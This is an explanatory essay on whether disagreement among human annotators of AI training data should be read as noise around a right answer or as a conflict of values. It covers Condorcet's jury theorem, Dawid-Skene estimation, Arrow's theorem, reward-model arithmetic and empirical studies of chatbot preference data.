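# When human judgments differ: disagreement as uncertainty about a right answer or as conflict to be settled fairly

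## What are the two ways to read a disagreement?

Many AI systems learn from human judgments. People called annotators label photographs, flag abusive comments or pick the better of two chatbot answers, and developers use the results to train and test the systems. Annotators often give different answers to the same question, and a developer then has to decide how to interpret the disagreement. Some annotators may have got the answer wrong, and more data and better checking can reduce such errors. Or they may simply want different things, in which case the developer needs a fair way to settle the conflict.

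A user tells a chatbot that they are panicking about a presentation they have to give tomorrow. Answer A warmly acknowledges the stress, suggests one quick practice run and tells the user to rest. Answer B bluntly tells the user to practise the slides, sleep and stop overthinking. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training chatbots, uses this pair to illustrate differences of style. Suppose that 100 annotators have to choose the more helpful answer, and that 60 choose A and 40 choose B.

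### Five sources of the same split

Some of the 100 may have made mistakes, such as clicking the wrong button, skimming the text or misunderstanding the instructions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes an annotator who scored the same useless reply twice, giving it 47 and 1 on a 100-point scale. The chatbot had only repeated the user's message, so the 1 is fair, and the 47 suggests that the annotator had not read carefully.

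The question may also have been unclear. The same paper points out that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Someone who has support in mind will lean towards A, and someone who wants a quick instruction may well pick B. They might agree if both were asked the same precise question. Asking each of them the original question again would not expose the problem, because each would consistently answer their own version of it.

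Annotators may also disagree because they have different information. One who coaches nervous speakers may know whether a late practice run calms people or makes them more anxious, while most of the others will be guessing. Extra knowledge does not always help. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) asked medical experts and lay workers what relation a sentence expressed between two terms. One sentence mentioned the first physician to identify the relationship between haemophilia and a joint disease, haemophilic arthropathy. The experts marked the relation as "causes" because they knew that haemophilia causes the disease. The lay workers read the sentence literally and marked no relation, which was closer to what the task required.

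People can also disagree because their values or interests differ. Some people want comfort from a chatbot and others find it patronising, and neither group is misinformed. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) gives an example from a public dataset in which two annotators compared lists of blue cocktails. One preferred the list that went straight to the recipes, and the other preferred the one with a chatty introduction. In a second example, the annotators chose different answers to the question of whether a language model would need a body to be sentient. One answer said no, and the other called the question open. Xu and colleagues count this as a difference of preference, but it could equally be a disagreement about the facts.

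Finally, some annotators may have had no opinion at all. Survey researchers call an answer from such a person a non-attitude. Ghafouri and colleagues trace the idea to Converse (1964), who asked the same people the same political questions at different times and found only a weak correlation between their answers on several issues. In the most striking case from Ghafouri and colleagues, a chatbot replied to "Hello" with a routine greeting, and one annotator scored the same exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

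Other lists are similar. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 120 works, reports an earlier scheme with four causes of disagreement: sloppy annotation, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. That scheme leaves out people with no opinion. A single split can also have several causes. If 40 of 100 annotators have no view and pick at random, about 20 of them land on each side. If the other 60 divide 40 to 20, the overall split is about 60 to 40, which understates the two-to-one preference among people who have a view.

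### The uncertainty reading and the conflict reading

On the uncertainty reading, differing judgments are imperfect reports of one right answer, which a developer can estimate from them. Either A or B is more helpful, and the 100 votes are evidence about which. On the conflict reading, differing judgments express different values or interests, none of which is mistaken. The votes are then demands about how the chatbot should behave, and the developer has to combine or represent them fairly.

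Voting theory has long contained both ideas. Conitzer and Sandholm (2012) describe them in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*. In one view, voters' preferences are idiosyncratic, and an election is meant to find a compromise that serves their combined welfare. In the other, some candidates are better than others before anyone votes, and each vote is a noisy estimate of that quality. They trace the second view to the eighteenth-century French thinker Condorcet, who imagined voters each ranking two candidates correctly with a probability above one half. *Objective Social Choice* (2020) calls this tradition "objective" and the one that starts from individual preferences "subjective".

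Slips and differences of information fit the uncertainty reading. A person who slips would correct the answer on a second look, and a larger sample reduces the effect of slips so long as they do not favour one side. People with different information are seeking the same answer from different evidence, so pooling that evidence should bring them closer to it. A majority vote is a crude way to pool it, however. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, observe that such a vote can discard the judgments of the people who know most, on objective tasks as well as political ones. A developer who firmly believes there is a single right answer therefore still has good reason to look closely at the 40.

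Disagreements about values and interests suit the conflict reading. If a population is divided 60 to 40 over how much comfort it wants from a machine, adding ten thousand annotators would give a more precise estimate of that split but would not change it.

Neither reading fits an unclear question, because the annotators are not disagreeing about the same thing. The remedy is to reword the task and ask again, although this may only reveal a conflict, since people sometimes read "helpful" differently because they value different things. Neither reading fits non-attitudes either, because someone with no view offers no evidence about the right answer and has no position that a fair procedure must take into account. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend leaving such answers out or giving them less weight. There is some reason to doubt that these answers are random and cancel out. When annotators rated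 how harmful various prompts were, the less consistent half gave scores about 13 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than the more consistent half. This evidence is not conclusive, because inconsistency is only a rough sign of having no opinion.

Xu and colleagues distinguish disagreement from shared indifference, where most people consider two answers equally good. If people can choose only A or B, an indifferent group and a deeply divided one can both split 60 to 40.

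### How annotation works, and how comparisons train a chatbot

In ordinary annotation, people label a set of examples, such as marking online comments "toxic" or "not toxic". A program learns from some of the examples, and developers test it on others it has not seen. They call the label they take to be correct the ground truth, or gold standard. Aroyo and Welty explain that projects usually judge label quality by agreement, which is roughly the chance that two annotators give the same label, adjusted for luck. The chatbot comparison does badly by that measure, because two annotators drawn at random from the 100 agree about 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if they tossed coins.

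Most projects would never notice the split, though. Aroyo and Welty reported in 2015 that more than 90 per cent of examples typically had only one annotator. If one of the 100 annotators had judged the example alone, the records would show just a vote for A or a vote for B. A majority vote among three would have produced A about 65 per cent of the time and B the rest.

Training a chatbot from human feedback builds on the same kind of work. Lambert describes three steps. Developers first train a language model on examples of questions and good answers, so that it responds to requests instead of just continuing a text. They then collect human comparisons of its answers and use them to train a separate reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, they adjust the chatbot by trial and error to produce higher-scoring answers. For InstructGPT, the 2022 system that set the pattern,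 OpenAI hired 40 labellers through contracting platforms, trained them and wrote detailed instructions for each task, according to *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022). Larger developers now buy comparisons from specialist firms. Lambert gives the example of a contract worth about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks.

The scores usually come from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, then

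chance that an annotator prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

A reward model that fits the 60–40 split exactly scores A higher than B by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. The effect of this small lead depends on how strongly the last training step favours higher-scoring answers. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), in an idealised case training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β sets how strongly training favours higher scores, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. If the chatbot initially gives A and B equally often, training with β at 1 makes it give A 60 per cent of the time, matching the annotators' split. With β at 10, it gives A about 98 per cent of the time.

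The arithmetic is the same whatever the reason the annotators differed, but its usual justification depends on that reason. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) note in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that the method assumes a true reward function, which people's choices reflect apart from noise. If this uncertainty reading is right, 0.41 measures how much better A is. If the annotators instead differ in their values, 0.41 is the result of a vote under a rule that nobody chose as a voting rule. Halpern and colleagues similarly say that where people really disagree, fitting the reward model amounts to aggregating their preferences. Many developers go further and keep only the majority's choice for each pair before training, which removes the 40 minority choices.

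AI systems now supply part of this feedback, and Lambert writes that they have largely replaced people in writing example answers. The picture is more mixed for comparisons, and leading companies still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. Having a model judge answers by written principles does not avoid disagreement, since people also disagree about the principles.

### From noise to signal to an end in itself

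Research on annotation began with the uncertainty reading but has moved far from it. Xu and colleagues describe a period before the 1990s when experts labelled data for narrow, well-defined tasks and everyone treated disagreement as error. Researchers later turned to large online crowds and to subjects such as hate speech, and the variation in labels became hard to ignore.

Aroyo and Welty made the best-known attack on the old view, writing that "Disagreement is not noise but signal". In one of their examples, a sentence calls antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, and all the annotators marked the relation between the two as "treats". Annotators gave differing answers for another sentence, which says that DDT was used against the insects that carry typhus when antibiotics were in short supply during the Second World War. That sentence only hints at what antibiotics do, and the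 researchers could tell from the disagreement that it was vague. Aroyo and Welty also warned against forcing agreement through stricter instructions. The guidelines of one earlier project treated geographic relations as fixed, so annotators had to mark a sentence about Monica Lewinsky coming somewhere to get away from the nation's capital as locating her in the capital.

Aroyo and Welty's examples do not support their much broader conclusion that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative. A vague sentence about typhus does not change the facts about typhus, and Aroyo and Welty still identified careless workers and labelled them low quality. The signal in their data was mostly about the wording of sentences and had little to do with anyone's values.

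Many researchers now use the term "human label variation", from Plank's (2022) *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, for differences between labels that are each plausible, as opposed to errors such as lapses of attention. Plank avoided "disagreement" because the word implies that the views cannot all hold. She accepted that a single ground truth makes sense for questions on which people largely agree, such as whether an image contains a bird or what the capital of Italy is. Her term covers more than conflict, since it includes ambiguous items and unsure annotators. In an example that Xu and colleagues cite, 100 annotators read that technological advances generally come in waves, and judged whether it follows that advances in electronics come in waves. Eighty-two said that it follows, 17 that it neither follows nor is contradicted, and one that it is contradicted. Nobody's interests are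 at stake in this example, and the answers depend on how people relate "electronics" to "technological advances".

Xu and colleagues, Plank among them, went further in 2025, arguing that developers should preserve label variation as a *Selbstzweck*, an end in itself, because it embodies the plurality of human values, whether or not it makes a model more accurate. This idea belongs with pluralistic alignment, research on AI systems that reflect many people's values instead of one average. It is a moral position, persuasive for the annotators who want different things from a chatbot but less so for the 17 who hesitated over electronics, whose answers are worth keeping mainly as evidence about the question. Xu and colleagues also concede that separating variation from error reliably remains difficult, so preserving variation will also preserve some errors.

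Researchers continue to criticize the idea of ground truth. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed research from seven leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, and they call the whole paradigm a fallacy because it treats disagreement as technical noise. Practice has changed more slowly. Xu and colleagues found that the major public preference datasets still used one annotator per item or merged several annotators' judgments into a single label. The September 2026 version of Lambert's book still lists whether to treat disagreement as noise or signal among the field's open questions.

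### Mistake theory and conflict theory

Outside AI research, the distinction is best known from politics. Scott Alexander popularised it in January 2018 in *Conflict Vs. Mistake*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, and credited a commenter with the idea. Mistake theorists treat politics as medicine, with citizens as doctors arguing over the diagnosis of an ill state. Conflict theorists treat it as war between blocs with opposed interests, in which debate has at most a minor clarifying role. Alexander thought mistake theory was probably more helpful in general, but granted that both can be partly true. Richard Ngo disputed that ranking within weeks, in *In defence of conflict theory* (2018).

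Alexander's conflict theorist only partly resembles a developer who reads annotators' disagreements as conflict. The theorist mostly sees the powerful against the powerless and wants one side to win, whereas the developer is looking for terms that both sides could accept. The "hard" conflict theorist, a variant Alexander mentions in passing, is a closer match. This theorist sees clashes between differing but understandable worldviews.

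A developer can apply either reading to either kind of disagreement, but only two of the four possible combinations are correct. The table leaves out unclear questions and non-attitudes because neither reading suits them.

| True source of the disagreement | Developer applies the uncertainty reading | Developer applies the conflict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Slips or different information | Correct: better evidence brings the estimate closer to the answer. | **Error treated as conflict:** a mistake gets a share of the outcome as if it were a legitimate interest. |
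| Different values or interests | **Conflict treated as noise:** the minority's values disappear as if they were slips. | Correct: the task is to find fair terms between the groups. |

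## What does each reading assume, and what does it tell an AI system to do?

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The uncertainty reading owes much of its appeal to a theorem that Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group chooses between two options by majority vote, and one option is correct whatever the group thinks. Suppose also that each member picks the correct option with the same probability p, which is greater than one half, and that their errors are independent, so learning that one member was wrong doesn't change the probability that another was. Then the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

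The improvement is quick. If each judge is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right about 65 per cent of the time and a majority of eleven about 75 per cent. For 101 judges, the probability that at least 51 are right is

Σ (from k = 51 to 101) C(101, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(101−k) ≈ 0.98,

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of 101. About 61 of the judges will be right on average, and the number seldom strays far enough from 61 to fall below 51. The result also works in reverse. If each judge were right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority would be wrong about 98 per cent of the time.

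Independence is the hardest assumption to satisfy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a secret ballot does not guarantee it, because people who never influence one another may still rely on the same evidence, concepts or methods. Suppose the evidence is sound in three cases out of four, when each judge is right 70 per cent of the time, and misleading in the fourth, when each judge is right only 30 per cent of the time. Each judge is then right 60 per cent of the time overall. But a majority of 101 judges, or even of a million, is right only about 75 per cent of the time, because it is almost always right on sound evidence and almost always wrong on misleading evidence.

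Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, prove a version of the theorem that allows for this. They assume only that people tend to be competent, meaning that circumstances that help them are at least as common as circumstances that mislead them to the same degree. Larger groups are then still more accurate, but their accuracy typically levels off below 1.

Annotators work from the same instructions and examples, and often see the same screen. *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018), which proposes a quick method for combining crowd labels, defends its independence assumption by saying that crowd workers generally do not know each other and often live far apart. That rules out copying, but workers can still make the same mistakes. In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter recall a project to mark names in text in which annotators tended to miss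 the same hard-to-spot names, and so agreed on the wrong answer.

### Estimating the answers and the annotators together

Condorcet assumes that all judges are equally accurate, but annotators vary. A developer who knew how accurate each annotator was could give the better ones more weight. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to estimate each person's accuracy and the right answers together, without knowing either beforehand. They were working on patient records, where several doctors may take a history from the same patient and write down different things.

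Suppose five annotators label six comments as toxic or fine.

| Comment | Ana | Ben | Cara | Dan | Eve | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | toxic | toxic | fine | fine | toxic | toxic |
| 2 | toxic | toxic | toxic | toxic | fine | toxic |
| 3 | fine | fine | toxic | fine | fine | fine |
| 4 | fine | fine | fine | toxic | fine | fine |
| 5 | fine | fine | fine | fine | toxic | fine |
| 6 | toxic | toxic | fine | fine | fine | fine |

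The developer starts with a guess at the true labels, which can be the majority vote. That vote labels comments 1 and 2 toxic and the other four fine.

The developer next estimates each annotator's error rates as if that guess were correct. Each person has two rates, because someone may be good at catching toxic comments and still raise many false alarms. Ana and Ben each caught both toxic comments and wrongly flagged one of the four fine comments (comment 6). Cara, Dan and Eve each caught one of the two toxic comments and wrongly flagged one of the four fine ones. The developer also notes that two of the six comments, or a third, are toxic.

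The developer then uses these rates to reconsider every label. For comment 6, Ana and Ben said toxic and the others said fine. Multiplying the share of comments of each kind by the chance of each person's answer gives

- if toxic: 1/3 × 1 × 1 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 ≈ 0.042
- if fine: 2/3 × 1/4 × 1/4 × 3/4 × 3/4 × 3/4 ≈ 0.018

The probability that the comment is toxic is therefore 0.042 / (0.042 + 0.018), or about 70 per cent. Two votes have beaten three.

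The developer now repeats the last two steps, using the new probabilities in place of the majority's labels. Ana and Ben look more accurate, because their verdict on comment 6 is now probably right, and the other three look less accurate. The probability that comment 6 is toxic rises to about 97 per cent in the second round and above 99.9 per cent in the third. *SkillAggregation* (2024) sets out the algorithm for yes-or-no labels. The algorithm stops when the estimates barely change or after a fixed number of rounds, and then gives each item its more likely label.

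In this example, the estimates settle on Ana and Ben making no errors. Cara, Dan and Eve each call a third of the toxic comments toxic and also a third of the fine ones, so their labels carry no information and don't affect the result. Six comments are far too few to justify such confidence. Passonneau and Carpenter had much more data, with up to 25 crowd workers judging which sense of a word a sentence used, and they added a small fraction to every count to keep the estimates stable. Most of their labels were highly certain, even for words that trained annotators had often disagreed on, and they cost less than half as much as conventional annotation.

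That certainty depends on the model being right. The algorithm had no correct labels to work from. It gave Ana and Ben their weight because they agreed with each other and usually with someone else. Two people who shared a mistaken idea about a piece of slang, or a low tolerance for insults, could have gained weight in the same way. Passonneau and Carpenter acknowledge that the model cannot identify the true labels if too many annotators deliberately give wrong answers. It also cannot distinguish a true label from a shared taste, because it assumes that each comment has one true label.

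### How a majority can go wrong with nobody mistaken

On the conflict reading, a vote is a report of what someone wants, and the report can be perfectly accurate. Return to the 100 annotators who split 60 to 40 over the two replies to a nervous speaker. Suppose that the 60 who prefer the warm reply would each gain 1 unit of satisfaction from getting it instead of the blunt one. The 40 who prefer the blunt reply find the warm one patronising, and would each lose 3 units. The total effect of choosing the warm reply is

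(60 × 1) − (40 × 3) = −60.

The majority has chosen the option that leaves the group worse off in total. All 100 people know their own preferences and reported them honestly, so closer checking would reveal no errors. With a 60–40 split, the majority's choice lowers the total whenever each person in the minority loses more than one and a half times what each person in the majority gains.

The calculation assumes that a unit of satisfaction means the same for everybody and that the total is what counts. Both assumptions can be disputed. Someone who believes that a majority is entitled to have its way could know all these numbers and still choose the warm reply. That belief is about fairness, and no theorem about the accuracy of juries supports it.

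Pivato (2013) shows in *Statistical utilitarianism* that in large populations that satisfy certain statistical regularities, several common voting rules often pick the option with the highest total welfare, or one close to it. More data can therefore help on the conflict reading too. In the 60–40 example, though, one side systematically has more at stake, and ballots that record only a choice between two replies don't show this.

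### Arrow's theorem and the information it leaves out

Rankings contain more information than single choices, but combining them by majority vote can fail. Suppose one person ranks three replies A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. These majority preferences form a cycle, so majority voting yields no collective ranking.

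Around 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. Suppose there are at least three options, and a rule must turn any set of individual rankings into one collective ranking without circles. It would be natural to ask for three more things:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
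- No single person's ranking always decides the outcome.

Arrow showed that no rule satisfies all of these conditions.

It is easy to read too much into the theorem. Slavkovik (2016), in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, takes it to mean that there are many ways to combine judgments and no ideal one, so people still have to work out which suits a given problem. The theorem applies only to rules whose sole input is rankings. A ranking does not record how strongly a person prefers one option to another, or how one person's gain compares with someone else's loss. Those facts made the difference in the example of the 60 and the 40. If a developer could measure gains and losses on a common scale, adding them up would produce a collective ranking without circles or a dictator, and the order of any two options would depend only on what people stood to gain or lose from those two.

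Getting that information is hard because people who know that strength of feeling counts have a reason to exaggerate. Dietrich and List describe the same problem in an expert panel that averages its members' estimates. A member who thinks the others' estimates are too low can pull the average up by reporting a higher figure than they believe. Using the median for a single question removes this incentive, but it also ignores how far anyone's estimate is from the middle.

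Arrow's theorem is less troubling on the uncertainty reading. One of its conditions is that the collective ranking of A and B should depend only on how people rank A against B. This seems fair when votes are claims but much less reasonable when they are evidence, because how people rank A and B against a third option may well help show which of the two is better.

### When a voting rule is also an estimator

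A maximum likelihood estimator picks the answer that would have made the observed data most probable. To use one on votes, a developer needs a noise model, which is an assumption about how likely each vote is when a given option is correct. For the 60–40 split, the model might be that each annotator independently picks the better reply with probability 0.6. If A is better, the probability of these particular votes is 0.6^60 × 0.4^40. If B is better, it is 0.6^40 × 0.4^60. The first probability is (0.6/0.4)^20, or about 3,300, times the second, so the estimator picks A, as majority rule does.

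With more than two options, the estimate depends on the noise model. The economist Peyton Young worked out the results for Condorcet's own model in a series of papers, including one from 1988, and *Voting rules as statistical estimators* (Pivato, 2011) summarises them. To find the most probable complete ranking, the estimator is the Kemeny rule, which chooses the ranking that conflicts least with voters' pairwise preferences. To find the single best option, Young obtained the Borda rule, which gives an option a point each time a voter ranks it above another. In an idealised case, training a reward model on comparisons also ranks answers by their Borda scores.

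Conitzer and Sandholm asked which familiar voting rules have a noise model that would justify them. They required voters' errors to be independent and to follow the same pattern for everyone. All rules that award points by position have such a model, including Borda and plurality, where the option with the most first places wins. The Bucklin rule does not have one. It looks at each voter's top choice, then their top two, and so on, until an option appears on more than half of the lists. Conitzer and Sandholm constructed two groups of voters that each produce the same winner under this rule but a different one when the groups are merged. A rule justified by such a noise model could not do this, because two independent bodies of evidence for the same conclusion must still support it when combined.

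Testing whether a voting rule is a maximum likelihood estimator can't distinguish between rules unless votes are assumed to be independent. Conitzer and Sandholm show that any rule passes without this assumption, because one can suppose that the votes never come out in a way that would make the rule choose wrongly.

The same points-based rules have a second justification. *Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting* (Nathan, 2023) illustrates it with plurality voting. Plurality maximises total benefit if each voter gets a benefit of 1 when their candidate wins and 0 otherwise. It also gives the best estimate of the correct candidate, if there is one and each voter is more likely to vote for that candidate than for any other. Nathan restates Pivato's result that a rule maximises total benefit for some set of benefits exactly when it is a maximum likelihood estimator for some noise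 model. Taking the logarithm of each vote's probability turns the product of probabilities into a sum, and each logarithm can then be treated as a benefit. Pivato's version also requires, roughly, that the scoring not favour some outcomes in advance.

The conversion also works for unequal weights. In the 60–40 example, if each of the 40 counts three times because they have three times as much at stake, the blunt reply wins by 120 to 60. An estimator would use the same weights if it assumed that the 60 were each right 60 per cent of the time and the 40 were each right about 77 per cent of the time, because the logarithm of the odds of being right is three times as large for the second group. Two developers could therefore use the same formula and get the same winner, even if one triples the votes because those people would suffer more and the other because they know more.

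We therefore cannot tell which reading is correct from the choice of voting rule or from the votes. The equivalence shows that a suitable noise model exists, not that people's votes came about in that way. Pivato proves that the same rule fits a whole family of noise models, from voters who are almost guessing to voters who almost never err, so the rule does not even determine how noisy the votes are. The equivalence is most useful for exposing assumptions. A developer who claims to be estimating the right answer can write down the noise model that the method requires and ask whether it is believable. A developer who claims to be serving people's interests can do the same with the benefits that the method implies.

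### Scoring a system against people who disagree

A developer would evaluate a system differently under each reading. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, distinguish two models of raters, which correspond to the two readings. In the objective model, a system is useful to the extent that it matches the true labels. In the subjective model, it is useful to the extent that it matches the judgment of a randomly chosen person. Suppose 90 per cent of raters say one post breaks a community's rules and 60 per cent say so of another. The first post is a worse violation under the subjective model, whereas under the objective model both may be violations, with the first just easier to recognise.

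Developers commonly score a system against the majority vote of a panel, which Resnick and colleagues show can mislead. Suppose that 60 per cent of people would call every item in a test positive, and a program always answers "positive". It matches 60 per cent of people's judgments, so on the subjective model its score should be 0.6. Against the majority vote of three raters it would score about 0.65, and against panels of 101 about 0.98. The jury theorem uses the same arithmetic. On the uncertainty reading, the score rises because large panels find the truth, while on the conflict reading it rises because their majority votes hide the judgments of the other 40 per cent of people.

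Resnick and colleagues therefore recommend scoring the system against each rater separately and averaging the scores. They recommend the same for some objective questions, where mistakes on obvious items are worse than mistakes on borderline ones. For example, a hospital may face greater liability for missing a tumour that 90 per cent of radiologists would have caught than for missing one that only 60 per cent would have, although the harm to the patient is the same.

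If there is a true label and all mistakes are equally bad, the developer should use the truth, such as the result of a biopsy. Without it, comparing a program with a panel of human labellers can mislead, whatever the panel's size. Suppose that human labels are 90 per cent accurate. A perfect program would agree with them 90 per cent of the time. A program that copied all the humans' mistakes and added as many of its own could agree with them just as often, while being right only 80 per cent of the time. Resnick and colleagues think that such cases are uncommon. That may be too optimistic for chatbots, which answer many factual questions that nobody has checked.

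The subjective model is also an incomplete account of conflict. It gives one point for each person who agrees with the system, so it would still favour the warm reply in the 60–40 example, even though the minority's losses are larger.

### What each reading demands in practice

On the uncertainty reading, a developer collects labels as evidence about the right answer. More labels help, especially from people who are likely to make different mistakes from the existing annotators, and a few checks against the truth may be more informative than thousands of extra votes. The annotators do not need to resemble the users. More accurate annotators should get more weight, sometimes much more. If their errors are independent, one judge who is right 90 per cent of the time outweighs five who are each right 60 per cent of the time. Passonneau and Carpenter point out that someone who always answers yes-or-no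 questions wrongly is as informative as someone who always answers them correctly, because the developer can reverse the wrong answers.

On the conflict reading, people's answers express what they want, so reversing them would be perverse. Each person's weight should depend on their claim on the outcome. The usual starting point is to weight everyone the system will affect equally, though there may be a case for giving more weight to people with more at stake. Who is asked therefore matters a great deal. The 40 labellers whom OpenAI hired for InstructGPT could be excellent at spotting false statements without having any standing to decide how much comfort millions of users should get.

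The chatbot should also behave differently under each reading. If one reply is better and the odds are 3,300 to 1 in favour of A, the chatbot should always give A, because giving B 40 per cent of the time would mean giving an answer that is almost certainly worse. If people want different things, it makes sense to give the minority some of what they want. The chatbot could give each user the style they prefer, or ask when it does not know. But some decisions have to be the same for everyone, such as whether a comment stays up on a public page.

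Whether to remove comment 6 in the table is a decision of that kind. A developer who trusts the Dawid-Skene estimates would follow Ana and Ben and remove it, giving no weight to the other three. A developer who thinks the five differ in how much rudeness they will tolerate would give Cara, Dan and Eve full weight again. That developer would then need to know how much each of the five would mind losing, which no table of labels contains.

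## Why do the people who label data disagree?

Researchers can rarely tell from labels alone why annotators disagree, so they have collected far more labels per item than usual, read the disputed items closely, or asked the annotators about themselves.

### Disagreement about what a sentence implies

In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) studied a task that seems to leave little room for opinion. Annotators read a sentence, assume it is true, and judge whether a second sentence is also true. For example, if three dogs are on a sidewalk, then there is more than one dog. The researchers took 100 sentence pairs from each of five existing datasets and showed each pair to 50 people, who rated it on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After removing unreliable workers and pairs with too few usable answers, they had 496 pairs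 with an average of 39 labels each.

If noise were the only reason for the differences, the answers to each pair should form a single bell curve around the right one. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten answers per pair and fitted two models to the rest, one with a single bell curve and one that could use several. A single curve was enough for most pairs, but for 20 per cent of pairs the flexible model put an estimated share of more than a fifth of the answers in a second cluster. Extra clusters also tended to improve predictions of the answers set aside, so collecting more labels would be unlikely to remove the splits.

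Some of the splits were about the meanings of words, such as whether swatting something is always forceful, or whether "she confessed that it happened" implies that it did happen. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested the effect of context on new material by showing people single words, whole sentences or full paragraphs. People disagreed more when they had more context, and the variance of their answers rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. In one case, people agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking. After they read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, many decided that it ruled out picnicking, while a smaller group still thought it possible.

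Longer texts are also more tiring, which could explain some of the extra variance. But fatigue should scatter people's answers rather than cluster them, and the evidence for separate clusters was stronger for sentences and paragraphs than for single words. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suggest that people share default interpretations of isolated words, and that a paragraph gives them more to interpret differently.

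A recurring split among annotators is not random, but one side may still be wrong. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes a related inference task in which typically only one label was correct, but annotators disagreed because some had difficulty imagining a scenario other than the obvious one.

It is also hard to predict from the sentences themselves where people will disagree. In *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, Choi (2026) tested whether people disagree more when a sentence contains words such as "not", "every" and "most", which change what conclusions follow from it. Across 3,113 inference items with 100 labels each, these features explained only a few per cent of the variation in disagreement. The dataset contained only items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so the figure might be different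 for ordinary items.

### Ten causes of disagreement about chatbot answers

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) did similar work on the comparisons that developers use to train chatbots. They obtained the individual judgments behind two datasets that had previously been public only in merged form. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators scored each answer separately for helpfulness, from 1 to 5. The researchers called a pair "diverging" if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39 per cent of pairs were diverging, compared with 24 per cent in HelpSteer2. Annotators strongly preferred opposite answers in 11 per cent of all pairs in MultiPref and 15 per cent in HelpSteer2.

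The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories, grouped into four classes. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a pair can have several causes.

| Class | Cause | Example of a request | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified request | Pretend to be a database server | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | Is gold or silver better for a gift necklace? | 38% | 44% |
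| Style | Format | Compare two regional styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | Write a bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | Explain Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | How may I physically discipline a pet? | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Ability | Solve a sum with garbled spelling | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | Design a game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
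| Refusals | Two ways of refusing | A question that assumes an ethnic group is privileged | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken answers | Find an algorithm for a problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. The "errors" in the table are the chatbot's mistakes, which some annotators may have missed or considered less serious than others did. The table has no row for an annotator who clicked carelessly or had no opinion. The researchers inferred the causes from the texts, so if someone clicked at random on a pair of answers with very different lengths, the disagreement could easily count as one about length. The researchers also agreed only moderately with each other. When three of them classified the same 50 pairs from each dataset,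 their kappa was just under 0.6, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The table is therefore a better guide to what people could reasonably have disagreed about than to why each of them did.

Even so, many of the causes it lists are neither simple noise nor a deep conflict of values. Length is the most common cause. The two answers about the necklace had 356 and 53 words, and a person who prefers the short one has not made a mistake. That preference isn't a matter of principle either, and people who differ on it are in conflict only if everyone has to get the same answer.

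Annotators also disagree because some requests are underspecified. When a user tells a chatbot to pretend to be a database server, one answer describes the server in the first person and the other imitates its command prompt. The annotators have to guess which the user wanted. There may well be a right answer, as the uncertainty reading assumes, but only the user knows it, so asking the user a clarifying question would help more than adding many more annotators.

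Disagreements about refusals come closest to a conflict of values, since people differ over what a chatbot should be willing to discuss. Safety and the manner of refusing were common causes of disagreement in MultiPref but absent from the HelpSteer2 sample. MultiPref includes prompts from a collection designed to test harmlessness, which probably explains much of the gap. The share of disagreements that involve values therefore depends heavily on the prompts a developer uses, so no single figure applies to human feedback in general.

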